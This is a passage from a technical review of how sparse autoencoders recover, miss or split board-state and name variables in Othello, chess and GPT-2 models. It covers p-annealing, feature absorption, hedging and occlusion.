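| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.36 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

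The clearest failure is "player can give check". The SAEs' coverage of 0.54 compares well with their scores for forks and pins, but SAEs on the random-weight model reached 0.52. A latent that is always active would also have an F1 score of 0.52 if the player can give check in 35% of positions. The best latent in the trained model therefore seems to carry very little information about this property, even though a linear probe recovers it from the same activations with an F1 of 0.93.

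The SAEs' poor scores on pins and forks are harder to interpret because the probes also score poorly, at 0.67 and 0.68. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the chess model does not represent these properties linearly and may not represent them at all.

The most impressive result is for en passant, a special pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside the player's own pawn. One latent identifies these positions with an F1 of 0.90, close to the probe's 0.96, while SAEs on the random-weight model reach only 0.06. The property is rare, so a latent that was always active would score close to zero. For capturing the queen, the combined latents score 0.62 and the probe scores 0.66. Most of the latents' shortfall from a perfect score is therefore also present in the linear probe, and only 0.04 is specific to the SAE.

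The two other high scores are less meaningful. SAEs on the random-weight model do almost as well on "player has a queen", because players have a queen in most positions and tend to lose it late in the game. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* removed the plus sign from the notation and found that the perfect score for check largely depends on it. The random-weight control does not reveal this dependence. The random-weight model also receives the plus sign, but its probe scores 0.00 for check, perhaps because the sign's effect has faded or mixed with other information by the token where Karvonen and colleagues take the activation. A low score for a random-weight model therefore shows that the trained model did something useful with its input, which could be as simple as carrying one character forward.

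### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues also used the board to test a new way of training SAEs. The standard penalty adds up the strengths of the active latents, so it charges as much for one latent at strength 4 as for four latents at strength 1. What researchers want to keep low is the number of active latents, L0, but they can't train on L0 directly because it changes in jumps and gives the training process no slope to follow. In p-annealing, the penalty is

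$$\lambda_s \sum_j f_j^{\,p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step and $p_s$ falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$ this is the standard penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, $f^p$ approaches 1 for every active latent, and the sum approaches L0.

With $p = 0.2$, the penalty for four latents at strength 1 is still 4, but the penalty for one latent at strength 4 is only $4^{0.2}$, or about 1.3. Training therefore now favours the single latent if both options reconstruct the activation equally well. The change also reduces shrinkage, the tendency of the standard penalty to push strengths below their best values. Weakening a latent from 4 to 3 lowers the penalty by 1 at $p = 1$ but by only 0.07 at $p = 0.2$, so the reduction is less likely to outweigh the lost accuracy.

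Starting with a low $p$ works poorly because the problem is then non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution that no small change would improve. Karvonen and colleagues saw this in early experiments, so they kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 steps and then lowered it steadily. Each time $p$ changed, they adjusted $\lambda$ to keep the total penalty on recent batches about the same. With a constant $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a fixed $p$.

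SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently had higher coverage than SAEs with the standard penalty. They were about as good as gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation to process each activation. The older measures ranked the methods differently. In chess, gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than standard SAEs with p-annealing, but did not capture the board any better.

Larger dictionaries also improved coverage and reconstruction. Some of the gain in coverage could be a selection effect, because the best of 8,192 latents for each property is more likely to score well by chance than the best of 4,096. Selection is less likely to explain the gain in reconstruction, since Karvonen and colleagues chose the high-precision latents on one set of games and scored them on another.

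### From 9 of 180 to 0.95

It may seem surprising that SAEs on much the same kind of model could find 5% of the board in one experiment and reconstruct 95% of it in another. But the experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Early experiment | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games used to train Othello-GPT | 640,000 | 20 million |
| Illegal moves by Othello-GPT | 5% | 0.01% |
| Latents in the SAE | 1,024 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
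| Activations used to train the SAE | about 21 million, with repeats | 300 million |
| States scored | empty, mine, yours | mine, yours |
| Standard for success | one latent with an AUROC above 0.9 | average F1, or the F1 of a combined prediction |

The weaker model can't be the whole explanation. Its probes misclassified 10% of squares, so it represented the board less accurately than the original Othello-GPT did, but the second group reported similar results from the original. That group used the same model and layer as Karvonen and colleagues, which suggests that the difference comes from how the SAEs were scored or trained.

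Scoring can account for much of the difference. For a property that is true 26.5% of the time, a latent with a precision and recall of 0.78 has an F1 of 0.78, the corrected average for Othello. This latent is active in 78% of the positions that have the property and in about 8% of those that do not. If its activation strength carries no further information, its AUROC is the average of 0.78 and 0.92, or about 0.85, which would fail the early test. An SAE could therefore have a latent like this for every disc on the board and still score 0 out of 120.

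The early test penalized latents that split a variable between them even more heavily. A latent with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.5 has an AUROC of only about 0.75. Two such latents covering different halves of the cases therefore add nothing to a count of latents with an AUROC above 0.9, although they greatly improve board reconstruction.

The treatment of empty squares had the opposite effect. All nine of the early successes were for empty squares, which Karvonen and colleagues do not score. With their choice of variables, no latent in the first SAE would have passed the threshold.

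The training of the SAEs must have mattered too. The early SAE left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and it was trained on less than a tenth as many activations as the later ones. Using separate encoder and decoder weights improved it slightly. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The results are still compatible, since few single latents match the state of a square closely enough to replace a probe, but a large set of latents together contains most of the information about the board.

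### Newer designs have not raised the best scores

Cao and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison for Othello. They evaluated eight kinds of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, on activations from the same layer that Karvonen and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues had already released five of these: standard and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, and a TopK SAE. Cao and colleagues trained the other three: a BatchTopK SAE, a SpaDE, which turns latents on according to how close the activation is to a set of learned prototypes, and a variant of SpaDE that uses angles instead of distances.

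SAEs with different numbers of active latents are hard to compare, so Cao and colleagues chose one SAE of each kind with an L0 as close as possible to 219; the actual values ranged from 184 to 260. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Linear probes on the same layer classified 99.4% of squares correctly, so almost all of the board could be read from the activations that all eight SAEs received. An SAE's design and settings can therefore halve the amount of the board that its high-precision latents recover.

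The range may exaggerate the differences between designs, because an SAE that works best at another level of sparsity is at a disadvantage here. The three new SAEs, unlike the five older ones, also trained on rescaled activations. In the wider search across many levels of sparsity, coverage peaked at about 0.5 on the scale that ends at 0.667, about the same as the 0.52 from 2024.

An L0 of 219 is also high for this model. An Othello board's state consists of 64 facts, one per square, and an activation has only 512 entries. Othello-GPT represents more than the board, so an SAE may well need more than 64 active latents, but a description with 219 parts is less sparse than a list of the discs on the board.

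A similar result holds in chess for the Matryoshka SAE, the design that did best on synthetic data. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference in coverage or board reconstruction between this design and standard, p-annealed, gated and TopK SAEs when L0 was 150 or less. Each design had its best scores in roughly this range, and the peaks were close together. At higher L0 the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse, possibly because 150 active latents is many for a model with 512 dimensions.

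This lack of progress may mean that the newer designs are no better at finding the variables in these models, or that the scores are close to the highest any faithful SAE could achieve. If some of the model's variables are arrangements of several pieces, an SAE that found exactly the model's variables would have a coverage well below 1. Neither score shows whether a shortfall comes from a limit of the SAE or from a mismatch between the model's variables and the researchers' list.

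### Neurons as a baseline

Baselines for an SAE include a random-weight model and the trained model's own neurons, the individual units in the hidden part of each layer. Yang and colleagues scored the neurons in layer 6 of their chess models as if they were latents, without training an SAE.

A model with 4,096 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.356 and a reconstruction score of 0.608. With 8,192 neurons per layer, coverage rose to 0.53. This was higher than the 0.45 coverage of an SAE on a model with 2,048 neurons per layer, and the two had a similar total number of parameters.

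They also designed a model to have interpretable neurons. MoE-X divides each layer into eight groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only two of them for each token, favouring those in which the fewest neurons will be active. Its neurons had a coverage of 0.428 and a reconstruction score of 0.840, nearly the same as the 0.85 of the best chess SAE in the main results of Karvonen and colleagues. A more conventional model with experts had a coverage of 0.424 and a reconstruction score of 0.734. The design therefore made little difference to how well single neurons matched single properties, but it considerably improved how much the neurons recovered in combination.

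These comparisons involve different models, and a wide model may represent the board more clearly, which would also help an SAE trained on it. Yang and colleagues did not train SAEs on their widest model, so the experiment does not show whether SAEs would add anything to it. But a coverage of about 0.5 does not prove that a decomposition succeeded, because ordinary neurons can reach it when there are enough of them.

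### Detecting illegal moves

The scores so far concern the board at one moment. Cao and colleagues also asked whether SAE latents make illegal moves easier to detect. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one, such as a move to an occupied square or one that traps none of the opponent's discs, and left the other moves unchanged.

Their detector uses no labels for illegal moves. It measures how far the activation travels from each move to the next:

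$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2$$

Here $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$. The typical distance changes during a game, so they subtract the average for that move number in legal games and divide by the standard deviation. They then reverse the sign, which gives a high value $g_t$ to an unusually short step. The final score compares four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four before it:

$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} g_{t+i} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_{t-i}\right)$$

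A high score means the steps became shorter than usual around the time of the move. Suppose the four earlier steps were average, with $g = 0$, and the next four were each half a standard deviation shorter than usual, with $g = 0.5$. Then $S_t$ is about 0.71. The threshold that best balances the two kinds of error is 0.618, so the detector would flag this move.

On ordinary activations, the detector separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68. It did better on moves that failed to trap any discs (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Cao and colleagues then measured the same distances between lists of latent strengths instead of activations. Several of the eight SAEs improved the result, and the gated SAE did best, at about 0.75.

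This is evidence that some SAEs rearrange the information in a useful way. The latent strengths are computed from the activation, so they can't contain new information, but a simple measure of distance works better on them than on the activation itself. The gain is modest and depends on the SAE. The gated SAE was also the best of eight on the test games, and selecting the top scorer would slightly exaggerate its advantage even if the designs were equally good.

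Training with labels again worked much better. A linear probe trained to distinguish legal from illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94 on ordinary activations. The probe needs only the activation at the move itself, while the detector also needs the next few moves. At the best threshold, the detector on ordinary activations flagged 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones, so in a game with few illegal moves, most of the moves it flagged would be legal.

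### SAEs on stronger chess models

Researchers have also applied SAEs to chess networks that play much better than the model trained on Lichess transcripts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work by Poupart, who used SAEs on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, to compare good and bad lines of play. These networks receive the position directly, so finding the pieces in their activations would be less impressive. The more interesting variables are those the network has to compute from the position, such as threats.

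*Playing Dumb* (2026) tests whether latents for such variables affect the choice of move. It uses Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. At low ratings, Maia-2 often predicts blunders, such as leaving a threatened piece where it is. But linear probes trained on its activations detected 172 concepts, including threats, forks and pins, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Maia-2 therefore seems to represent the threat even when it predicts a move that does not address it.

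The researchers trained SAEs with up to 16,384 latents and used labels for 93 chess concepts to choose the SAE whose best latents had the highest AUROC. For each concept they wanted to strengthen, they ranked the latents by AUROC and multiplied the strengths of the top 1 to 20 by a factor of 2 to 20. They tested this on 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with the concept but the move Maia-2 predicted at the lowest rating did not.

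At the lowest ratings, strengthening the latents that best match a concept raised the share of positions where Maia-2 predicted the best move from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening random latents raised it only to 16.3%. In positions where the unmodified network chose the wrong move, strengthening the matching latents lowered the share of moves that ignored the concept from 93.7% to 48.6%. These latents therefore influence the network's decisions about the concept, which neither coverage nor board reconstruction can establish.

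Retraining the last step of Maia-2, which turns the final activation into a move, worked much better and raised the share of best moves to 82.8%. But the retraining adjusted a whole layer of weights to predict the best moves, so this is not a fair comparison between latents and supervised directions. A closer comparison would strengthen the probe's direction for each concept instead of the latents. Multiplying the latents' strengths also limits what they can do, because a strength of zero stays at zero. If a latent for threatened knights does not activate for a particular threat, multiplying its strength cannot help the network respond to that threat.

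## Why do SAEs miss or split variables that supervised directions find?

A latent in a standard SAE can compute exactly what a linear probe computes, since both apply a cut-off to a weighted sum. An SAE with 4,096 latents could therefore contain a copy of every probe for the Othello board, but after training, even its best latents match the states of the squares only roughly. The cause must be the training objective, the activations, or settings such as the number of latents and the choice of layer.

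### One latent for two facts

When two facts occur together, the sparsity penalty is lower if an SAE represents them with one latent instead of two. Suppose that "white pawn on e4" and "white knight on f3" each add a vector of length 1 to the activation, and that the two vectors are perpendicular. Only the pawn is there in 10% of positions, only the knight in another 10%, and both in 20%. An SAE could have one latent for each piece, or it could have three latents, for the pawn alone, the knight alone, and both together.

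When both pieces are present, the activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is √2, or about 1.41. The joint latent can reconstruct it with that strength, while two separate latents need a total strength of 2.

| | Penalty, pawn only | Penalty, knight only | Penalty, both | Average penalty | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
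| Three latents | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

Both versions can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the three-latent version has the lower loss. The standard encoder can also compute these three latents. If $x$ and $y$ are the activation's components along the pawn and knight directions, then $x - y$ is positive only when the pawn is present alone, $y - x$ only when the knight is present alone, and $\sqrt{2}(x + y - 1)$ only when both are present.

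The penalty falls by 0.59 whenever both pieces are present, even if the two are uncorrelated, so the average saving is 0.59 times the share of positions with both. But each joint latent takes up a place in the dictionary, so an SAE with a limited number of latents gains most from joint latents for common pairs. The TopK SAE has no penalty, but it also benefits from joint latents, since each uses one of the $k$ active latents instead of two and leaves the other free to reduce the remaining error.

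In this example, the pawn is on e4 in 30% of positions. The joint latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3 for the pawn, so its F1 is 0.8. The pawn-only latent has an F1 of 0.5. Coverage would therefore fall from 1 to 0.8. Board reconstruction would stay at 1, because a rule that predicts the pawn when either latent is active is always right. With more pieces on the board, each piece has more partners. If five latents with no false positives each covered a different fifth of the pawn positions, the best F1 would be only 0.33, but the five together would still predict the pawn perfectly.

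Karvonen and colleagues found this pattern in both games, with reconstruction scores far above coverage. The argument predates those scores, since a commenter on the small Othello experiment from early 2024 had predicted from the sparsity penalty that combinations of latents would classify the board well. There are also individual examples, such as the chess latent for a white knight on f3 and a black bishop on g4.

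Two other results fit the joint-latent explanation less well. Coverage rose when Karvonen and colleagues doubled the number of latents, even though a larger dictionary has more room for joint latents, which should lower coverage. p-annealing also raised coverage, even though it should have favored joint latents more strongly. At $p = 0.2$, the penalty for the joint latent in the example is $1.41^{0.2}$, or about 1.07, compared with 2 for the separate latents. The joint latent's penalty is therefore 46% lower, compared with 29% lower under the standard penalty. Joint latents probably explain part of the gap, but other problems must also keep coverage down. The changes in width and penalty seem to have raised coverage more by reducing those problems than they lowered it by encouraging joint latents.

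### Absorption

Joint latents have an even greater advantage when one fact implies another. If the knight were on f3 only in positions with a pawn on e4, the dictionary would not need a knight-only latent. Two latents, one for "pawn alone" and one for "both", could then reduce the sparsity penalty without taking up an extra place in the dictionary.

Researchers call this feature absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track cities in the United States but does not activate on New York or Detroit, because latents for those two cities activate instead. The city latents' decoder vectors already include the direction for "US city", so activating the general latent as well would only add to the sparsity penalty. Anyone who used the general latent to detect US cities would unknowingly miss these two.

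A similar hierarchy exists on the Othello board. The early experiment found a latent for white discs on every square from F2 to F6, which implies a white disc on F3. If that latent's decoder vector already contains the direction for F3, a separate F3 latent is redundant in those positions. The F3 latent could then stay off when the evidence for a disc on F3 is strongest, which would lower its recall. Nobody has tested whether this happened, but it would explain how an SAE can have easily understood latents for runs of discs and poor latents for the individual squares.

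Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, because a wider SAE has more room for specific latents. The sparsity penalty also causes absorption, so minimising the same loss more thoroughly will not remove it.

### Dozens of facts at once

SAEs work best when few variables are active at a time, but every square of an Othello board is in some state at every move. An average board has about 34 discs. If an SAE represents all of them with 20 active latents, each latent must cover 1.7 discs on average, so some must be joint latents that represent more than one disc. Joint latents can also reduce the sparsity penalty, and the 34 discs form 561 pairs that could share a latent, compared with only three pairs for the three attributes of an IOI prompt.

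The SAE in the early Othello experiment had about 122 of its 1,024 latents (12%) active at a time. Its creators considered this L0 acceptable because a perfect SAE might use 64 latents for the squares and others for whatever else the model represents. The SAE still didn't learn one latent per square, although it had enough active latents to do so. A high L0 lets an SAE represent the squares separately but doesn't ensure that doing so minimizes the training loss.

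He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found an even denser case. They trained a smaller Othello model with six layers and 128-dimensional activations, then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the output of each attention layer and each MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). In the late MLPs, the average number of active latents sometimes approached 128, compared with the 10 to 20 they cite from earlier work on a 512-dimensional layer of a language model. Latents also activated more often as games went on and boards became more complicated.

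When an SAE's L0 equals the number of activation dimensions, sparsity no longer usefully restricts which latents can reconstruct the activations. Even 1,024 random vectors are normally enough to write any 128-dimensional activation as a sum of at most 128 of them with positive weights. An accurate reconstruction with 128 active latents is therefore no evidence that the latents are the model's variables.

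But the density may come partly from the settings. He and colleagues say their sparsity penalty may have been too weak, since their reconstructions were almost perfect and about 75% of the latents in each SAE never activated. That leaves around 256 working latents, so an L0 near 128 would mean that half of them are active on a typical input. A stronger penalty would have lowered L0, but the model would still have to track the same number of squares.

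Density also depends on the number of dimensions. The original Othello-GPT has about one active fact for every 15 dimensions (34 discs in 512 dimensions). This is not very different from IOI, where three attributes in a 64-dimensional head come to one for every 21. The model of He and colleagues has one for every four. Density alone therefore explains their results better than it explains those on the original model, where the number of possible combinations is probably more important.

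### Too few latents

Hedging is almost the reverse of absorption. It occurs when an SAE has too few latents to give each variable its own. Chanin and colleagues attribute it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

In their simplest experiment, they trained an SAE with a single latent on activations containing two perpendicular features of length 1. The main feature was present 25% of the time, and the other appeared only alongside it, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally, the latent would point exactly along the main feature, but it also pointed slightly towards the other. Its cosine similarity to the other feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the main one.

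A latent that mixes the two features can have a lower loss than one that points exactly along the main feature. The squared error of the pure latent is 0 when the main feature is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.05. If the biases are ignored, the best mixture gives the rarer feature 0.24 times the weight of the main one. This raises the error to about 0.05 in the more common case, when the main feature is alone, but lowers it to about 0.55 when both are present, for an average of 0.038.

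A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this case, because the second feature never appears alone, so the tilt never activates the latent on extra inputs. When the second feature could appear alone but was more likely when the first was present, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 removed the hedging, while 0.001 did not. When the features tended not to appear together, the latent learned a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. In both of these cases, an SAE with two latents learned the correct features despite the correlation.

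Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that now had their own latents, the old decoder vectors should change along the directions of the new decoder vectors. The change was larger than random directions would produce. It was greatest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell as the SAEs got wider, but it was still not zero at 65,536 latents.

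It is hard to say how much hedging matters for the board games. Chess has only 768 piece properties, so 4,096 latents would be enough for those alone, but nobody knows how many other variables the model represents. Hedging, unlike joint latents, predicts the improvement that Karvonen and colleagues saw with larger dictionaries. Some hedging would be harmless. A square can't hold both players' discs, so a latent for "mine" that includes a negative amount of "yours" may detect the disc better, much as a probe would.

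Hedging may also help explain why Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs in chess. Their early latents can't rely on more specific ones. This discourages absorption, but it also makes the early latents behave like a very narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the design by adjusting how much weight each level gets in the loss, but some absorption and hedging remained.

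### A longer vector hides a shorter one

Occlusion affects a whole attribute at once. For example, Makelov and colleagues' SAEs for the queries of the name mover head L10H0 learned latents for most IO names but hardly any S names.

They tested whether the settings caused the problem by training SAEs with a wide range of sizes and penalties, for up to 6,000 passes through the data. They used 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order. The table shows the share of names for which at least one latent had an F1 of 0.5 or more.

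| Penalty coefficient | IO, 1,024 latents | IO, 8,192 latents | S, 1,024 latents | S, 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

No setting produced S latents for more than 22 of the 216 names. Even at the best penalty, using eight times as many latents only raised the share of names with an S latent from 5% to 10%. The supervised dictionary needs only about 500 vectors for all three attributes, so the SAEs had more than enough latents to represent them.

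Makelov and colleagues noticed that the supervised vectors for IO names were somewhat longer than those for S names. The standard loss can turn a small difference in length into a large difference in reward. Suppose a variable adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation, and one latent points exactly along it. With strength $f$, its contribution to the loss is

$$(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The best strength is $m - \lambda/2$, which lowers the loss by $(m - \lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 2$, representing a vector of length 3 lowers the loss by 4, while representing one of length 2.5 lowers it by 2.25. The first vector is only 20% longer, but the reduction is 78% larger. Representing a variable with a length of $\lambda/2$ or less doesn't lower the loss, although a probe could still read the variable easily if there were little noise in that direction.

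To test the effect of length directly, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the supervised IO vector from each activation and trained new SAEs on the result:

$$a_\alpha = a - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}}$$

As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the number of IO names with a latent fell and the number of S names with a latent rose. The SAE had 1,024 latents and a penalty of 0.2. On the original activations, the SAE had learned latents for only 1% of S names with these settings. The S vectors had not changed, so the IO vectors must have been keeping the SAE from learning them. This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations in this section, since the experiment changes one property of the real activations and measures the effect on the latents.

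Length may not be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues also generated artificial activations by adding one of 216 random "IO" vectors to one of 216 random "S" vectors, with average lengths matching those in L10H0. SAEs easily found a latent with an F1 of at least 0.9 for each longer vector, but had more trouble with the shorter ones. This difference shrank and eventually disappeared as they lowered the F1 threshold. In the real head, the difference is very large even at a threshold of 0.5, so something else about the S information, such as how it is arranged or what other information is present, probably also makes it harder to find.

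Averages over labelled prompts don't have this problem, because the effects of the IO vectors cancel whatever their length.

### One binary variable, many latents

In the same queries, SAEs often split the order of the names (Pos) among ten or more latents. Each latent was active for a small subset of the prompts with one order. The subsets mostly didn't overlap, and Makelov and colleagues found no clear meaning in them. This over-splitting differs from a joint latent for a pawn and a knight, which has a simple description.

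Overfitting may contribute, but some of the splitting must reflect stable patterns in the activations. To test for overfitting, Makelov and colleagues compared Pos latents from SAEs with different random seeds, and from SAEs with different training data. In both cases, the latents were more similar than chance would predict. Subsets that came only from random starting values or from particular prompts would not be expected to recur.

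They then built a toy model in which splitting has a lower loss even with unlimited data. Each activation has 100 entries and equals either $\mu$ or $-\mu$, with equal probability, plus random noise:

$$a = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The only variable is the sign. The noise in each direction has a variance of 1, so the two groups overlap little along $\mu$, and a linear probe could identify the sign more than 95% of the time. The ideal SAE would have two latents, one along $\mu$ and the other along $-\mu$.

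These two latents lie on the same line, so they can reduce the error in only one of the 100 directions. The noise in the other 99 adds an average of 99 to the squared error, so the average loss can't go below 99. An SAE with many latents can reach a lower loss. Makelov and colleagues constructed one with 1,000 latents by drawing each encoder vector at random from the same distribution as the activations and pointing the decoder vector in the same direction. Each latent then contains a little of $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and a lot of random noise. Some of the 1,000 latents will by chance resemble the noise in a given activation, so the SAE can reconstruct part of the noise that the ideal SAE can't reconstruct.

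They compared the random SAE with the ideal SAE across a range of penalties, adjusting both for each penalty. The random SAE had a lower total loss until the penalty was so strong that the ideal latents were active on fewer than 2% of examples. SAEs with many latents trained on this data also learned solutions with many active latents. More data or longer training would not help, because the solution with two meaningful latents has a higher loss.

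The toy model exaggerates the problem. The squared length of $\mu$ is 4, while the noise has an average squared length of 100, so almost all of the reward for reconstruction comes from the noise. The activations of L10H0 contain names and other structured information, and nobody has shown that Pos is such a small part of them. The toy model does prove that an SAE can split a clear binary variable even without hierarchy, correlation or a shortage of data. Each Pos latent may likewise combine the order of the names with some unidentified variation in the prompts.

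### The choice of layer

SAEs also find more single-square variables in the middle layers of Othello models than in the late ones. In the early experiment, layers 2 and 3 gave the best results. Layer 3 had up to 30 accurate latents, but only one was for a square in the ring between the edge of the board and the squares around the centre. Another researcher who trained SAEs with 512 to 1,024 latents on the original Othello-GPT saw the same trend. Latents for single squares were rare in the late layers, where latents for combinations of neighbouring squares were more common.

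An SAE may miss a variable because the model represents it mainly in other layers. He et al. examined what each part of a six-layer Othello model adds to the residual stream. They found many latents for the square of the current move in the first layer, and latents for the board state mainly in the next four. In the last layer, the attention output had many latents for empty squares, and the MLP output had many for legal moves. Once the model has computed which moves are legal, it no longer needs the colour of every disc to predict the next move.

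But later layers still contain the information about the board, since linear probes become more accurate with depth. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written, so a probe can still read the board while the model is choosing a move. An SAE on the residual stream has to divide its latents between this information and what later layers have added. He et al. also note that activations get larger in later layers. If the vectors for single squares keep roughly the same length while later layers add larger vectors, occlusion could explain why the latents get worse as the probes get better. Nobody has tested this by shrinking the later contributions, as Makelov et al. did with the IO vectors.

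Karvonen and colleagues took their main results from layer 6, where the probes are accurate. That layer is a sensible place to look for a board representation, but it may not be the best one for SAEs, so this choice could explain some of the gap between latents and probes.

### Geometry

An SAE's encoder limits the shapes it can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For a standard latent, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, as it is for a latent in a JumpReLU SAE, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero. These designs therefore need a flat boundary between a variable's "yes" and "no" cases. In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to be among the $k$ strongest, so its region depends on the other latents and can have a more flexible shape. TopK suits variables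 that differ in angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, however complex.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits with artificial clusters. In two dimensions, standard and JumpReLU SAEs had a latent with an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no latent with an F1 above 0.5 for a cluster that a line could not separate. In 128 dimensions, they made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of directions, while the other designs adjusted how many latents they used. The SpaDE, which they designed to avoid both problems, had a latent with an F1 of 1 for each of the two-dimensional clusters.

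Linear probes also use flat boundaries and classify over 99% of squares correctly, so the need for a flat boundary can't explain why SAEs miss board variables. A more plausible cause is that TopK SAEs use a fixed number of active latents, while an Othello game begins with four discs and can end with 64. A $k$ of 34, the midpoint, would be too high early in the game and too low near the end.

Hindupur and colleagues also studied only variables that exclude each other, so each activation belonged to a single cluster. On an Othello or chess board, dozens of facts are true at once, and their vectors are added together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a distinction that is useful for this case.

 

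The paper distinguishes SAEs that treat concepts as directions from SAEs that treat them as points. The first kind reconstructs an activation as a sum of vectors with no upper limit, and the second as a weighted average of a few landmarks. The SpaDE is the second kind, because its strengths always add up to 1. Averaging landmarks makes sense for an activation that lies in one cluster, but it is a less natural way to describe 34 discs that each contribute separately. This may be why including the SpaDE in the Othello comparison by Cao and colleagues did not raise the best coverage above its 2024 level.

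### What better training can fix

Longer training and more data can help only if the solution researchers want has a lower loss than the one the SAE has already found. The early Othello SAE's reconstructions were fairly inaccurate, so it had room to improve this way. Researchers can also choose a better layer or a more suitable L0 without changing the objective.

Joint latents, absorption and over-splitting are harder to remove because they can lower the loss. A perfect optimiser would produce more of them wherever they did so. Reducing them requires a different objective, such as the Matryoshka loss, or a limit on what the SAE can represent.

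A wide search over dictionary sizes and penalties didn't solve occlusion for the standard SAE, so ordinary tuning is not enough. But short vectors are at a disadvantage partly because the standard penalty grows with activation strength, and gated and TopK SAEs avoid some of that penalty. They might therefore find more S names, although a TopK SAE could still drop the weaker variable if $k$ were too small.

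Adding latents reduces hedging but allows absorption and over-splitting. In the toy model with two groups, an SAE with exactly two latents reliably came close to the ideal solution at penalties between 1 and 3, while SAEs with many latents did not. Choosing that width, however, required knowing that there was only one binary variable to find.

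## Are the researchers' variables the model's own?

The explanations for missing and split variables all assume that an SAE should find the variables on the researchers' list, but the models may not use those variables. GPT-2 Small and Othello-GPT were trained only to predict the next token, and a different set of variables might let them do that equally well. If they use a different set, an SAE that found exactly those variables would get a low score, and researchers who tuned their SAEs to score higher would make them worse.

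Accurate linear probes can't rule out that the model uses different variables from the researchers'. Imagine a model that groups the Othello board into 32 pairs of neighbouring squares and has one direction for each of the nine states a pair can be in, such as "mine, then empty". That makes 288 directions, which fit easily into 512 dimensions. A probe could still read a single square without error, because "D3 is mine" is the sum of the three pair states in which D3 is mine. An ideal SAE for this model would have three latents where the probe has one direction. If the three states were equally common, each latent would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 for the square, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. Coverage would be poor even though the SAE had found the model's variables exactly.

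### What counts as a miss

The early Othello experiment, whose first SAE had accurate latents for only 9 of 180 board variables, started an argument about whether the model uses the researchers' variables. One commenter wrote that researchers don't get to pick the model's ontology, the set of variables into which it divides its world. They saw no clear reason to expect latents to classify the board as probes do, except perhaps for whether a square is a legal move. Another commenter suggested that long runs of same-coloured discs might be so common that an SAE does better to represent whole runs. In that case, changing the games might help much more than changing the SAE's training.

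The researcher who posted the experiment agreed that he couldn't pick the ontology, but thought the result mattered anyway. The probes had shown that the model contains a description of the board that people can understand, and the SAE missed most of it even though it found latents that people could interpret. So an SAE can have interpretable latents and still miss understandable variables that the model contains. He presented this as a single example and hoped that better training would fix the problem.

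His reply is convincing for anyone who wants to use SAEs to discover what information a model has. But it needs a stricter test of whether a variable is "there" than a successful probe. If a probe can read every square, it can also read the number of the player's discs in the top half of the board, or any other weighted count of discs. No dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every such count, and nobody would call their absence a failure. So we need some further reason to think the squares are the model's units.

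### Other lists for the names

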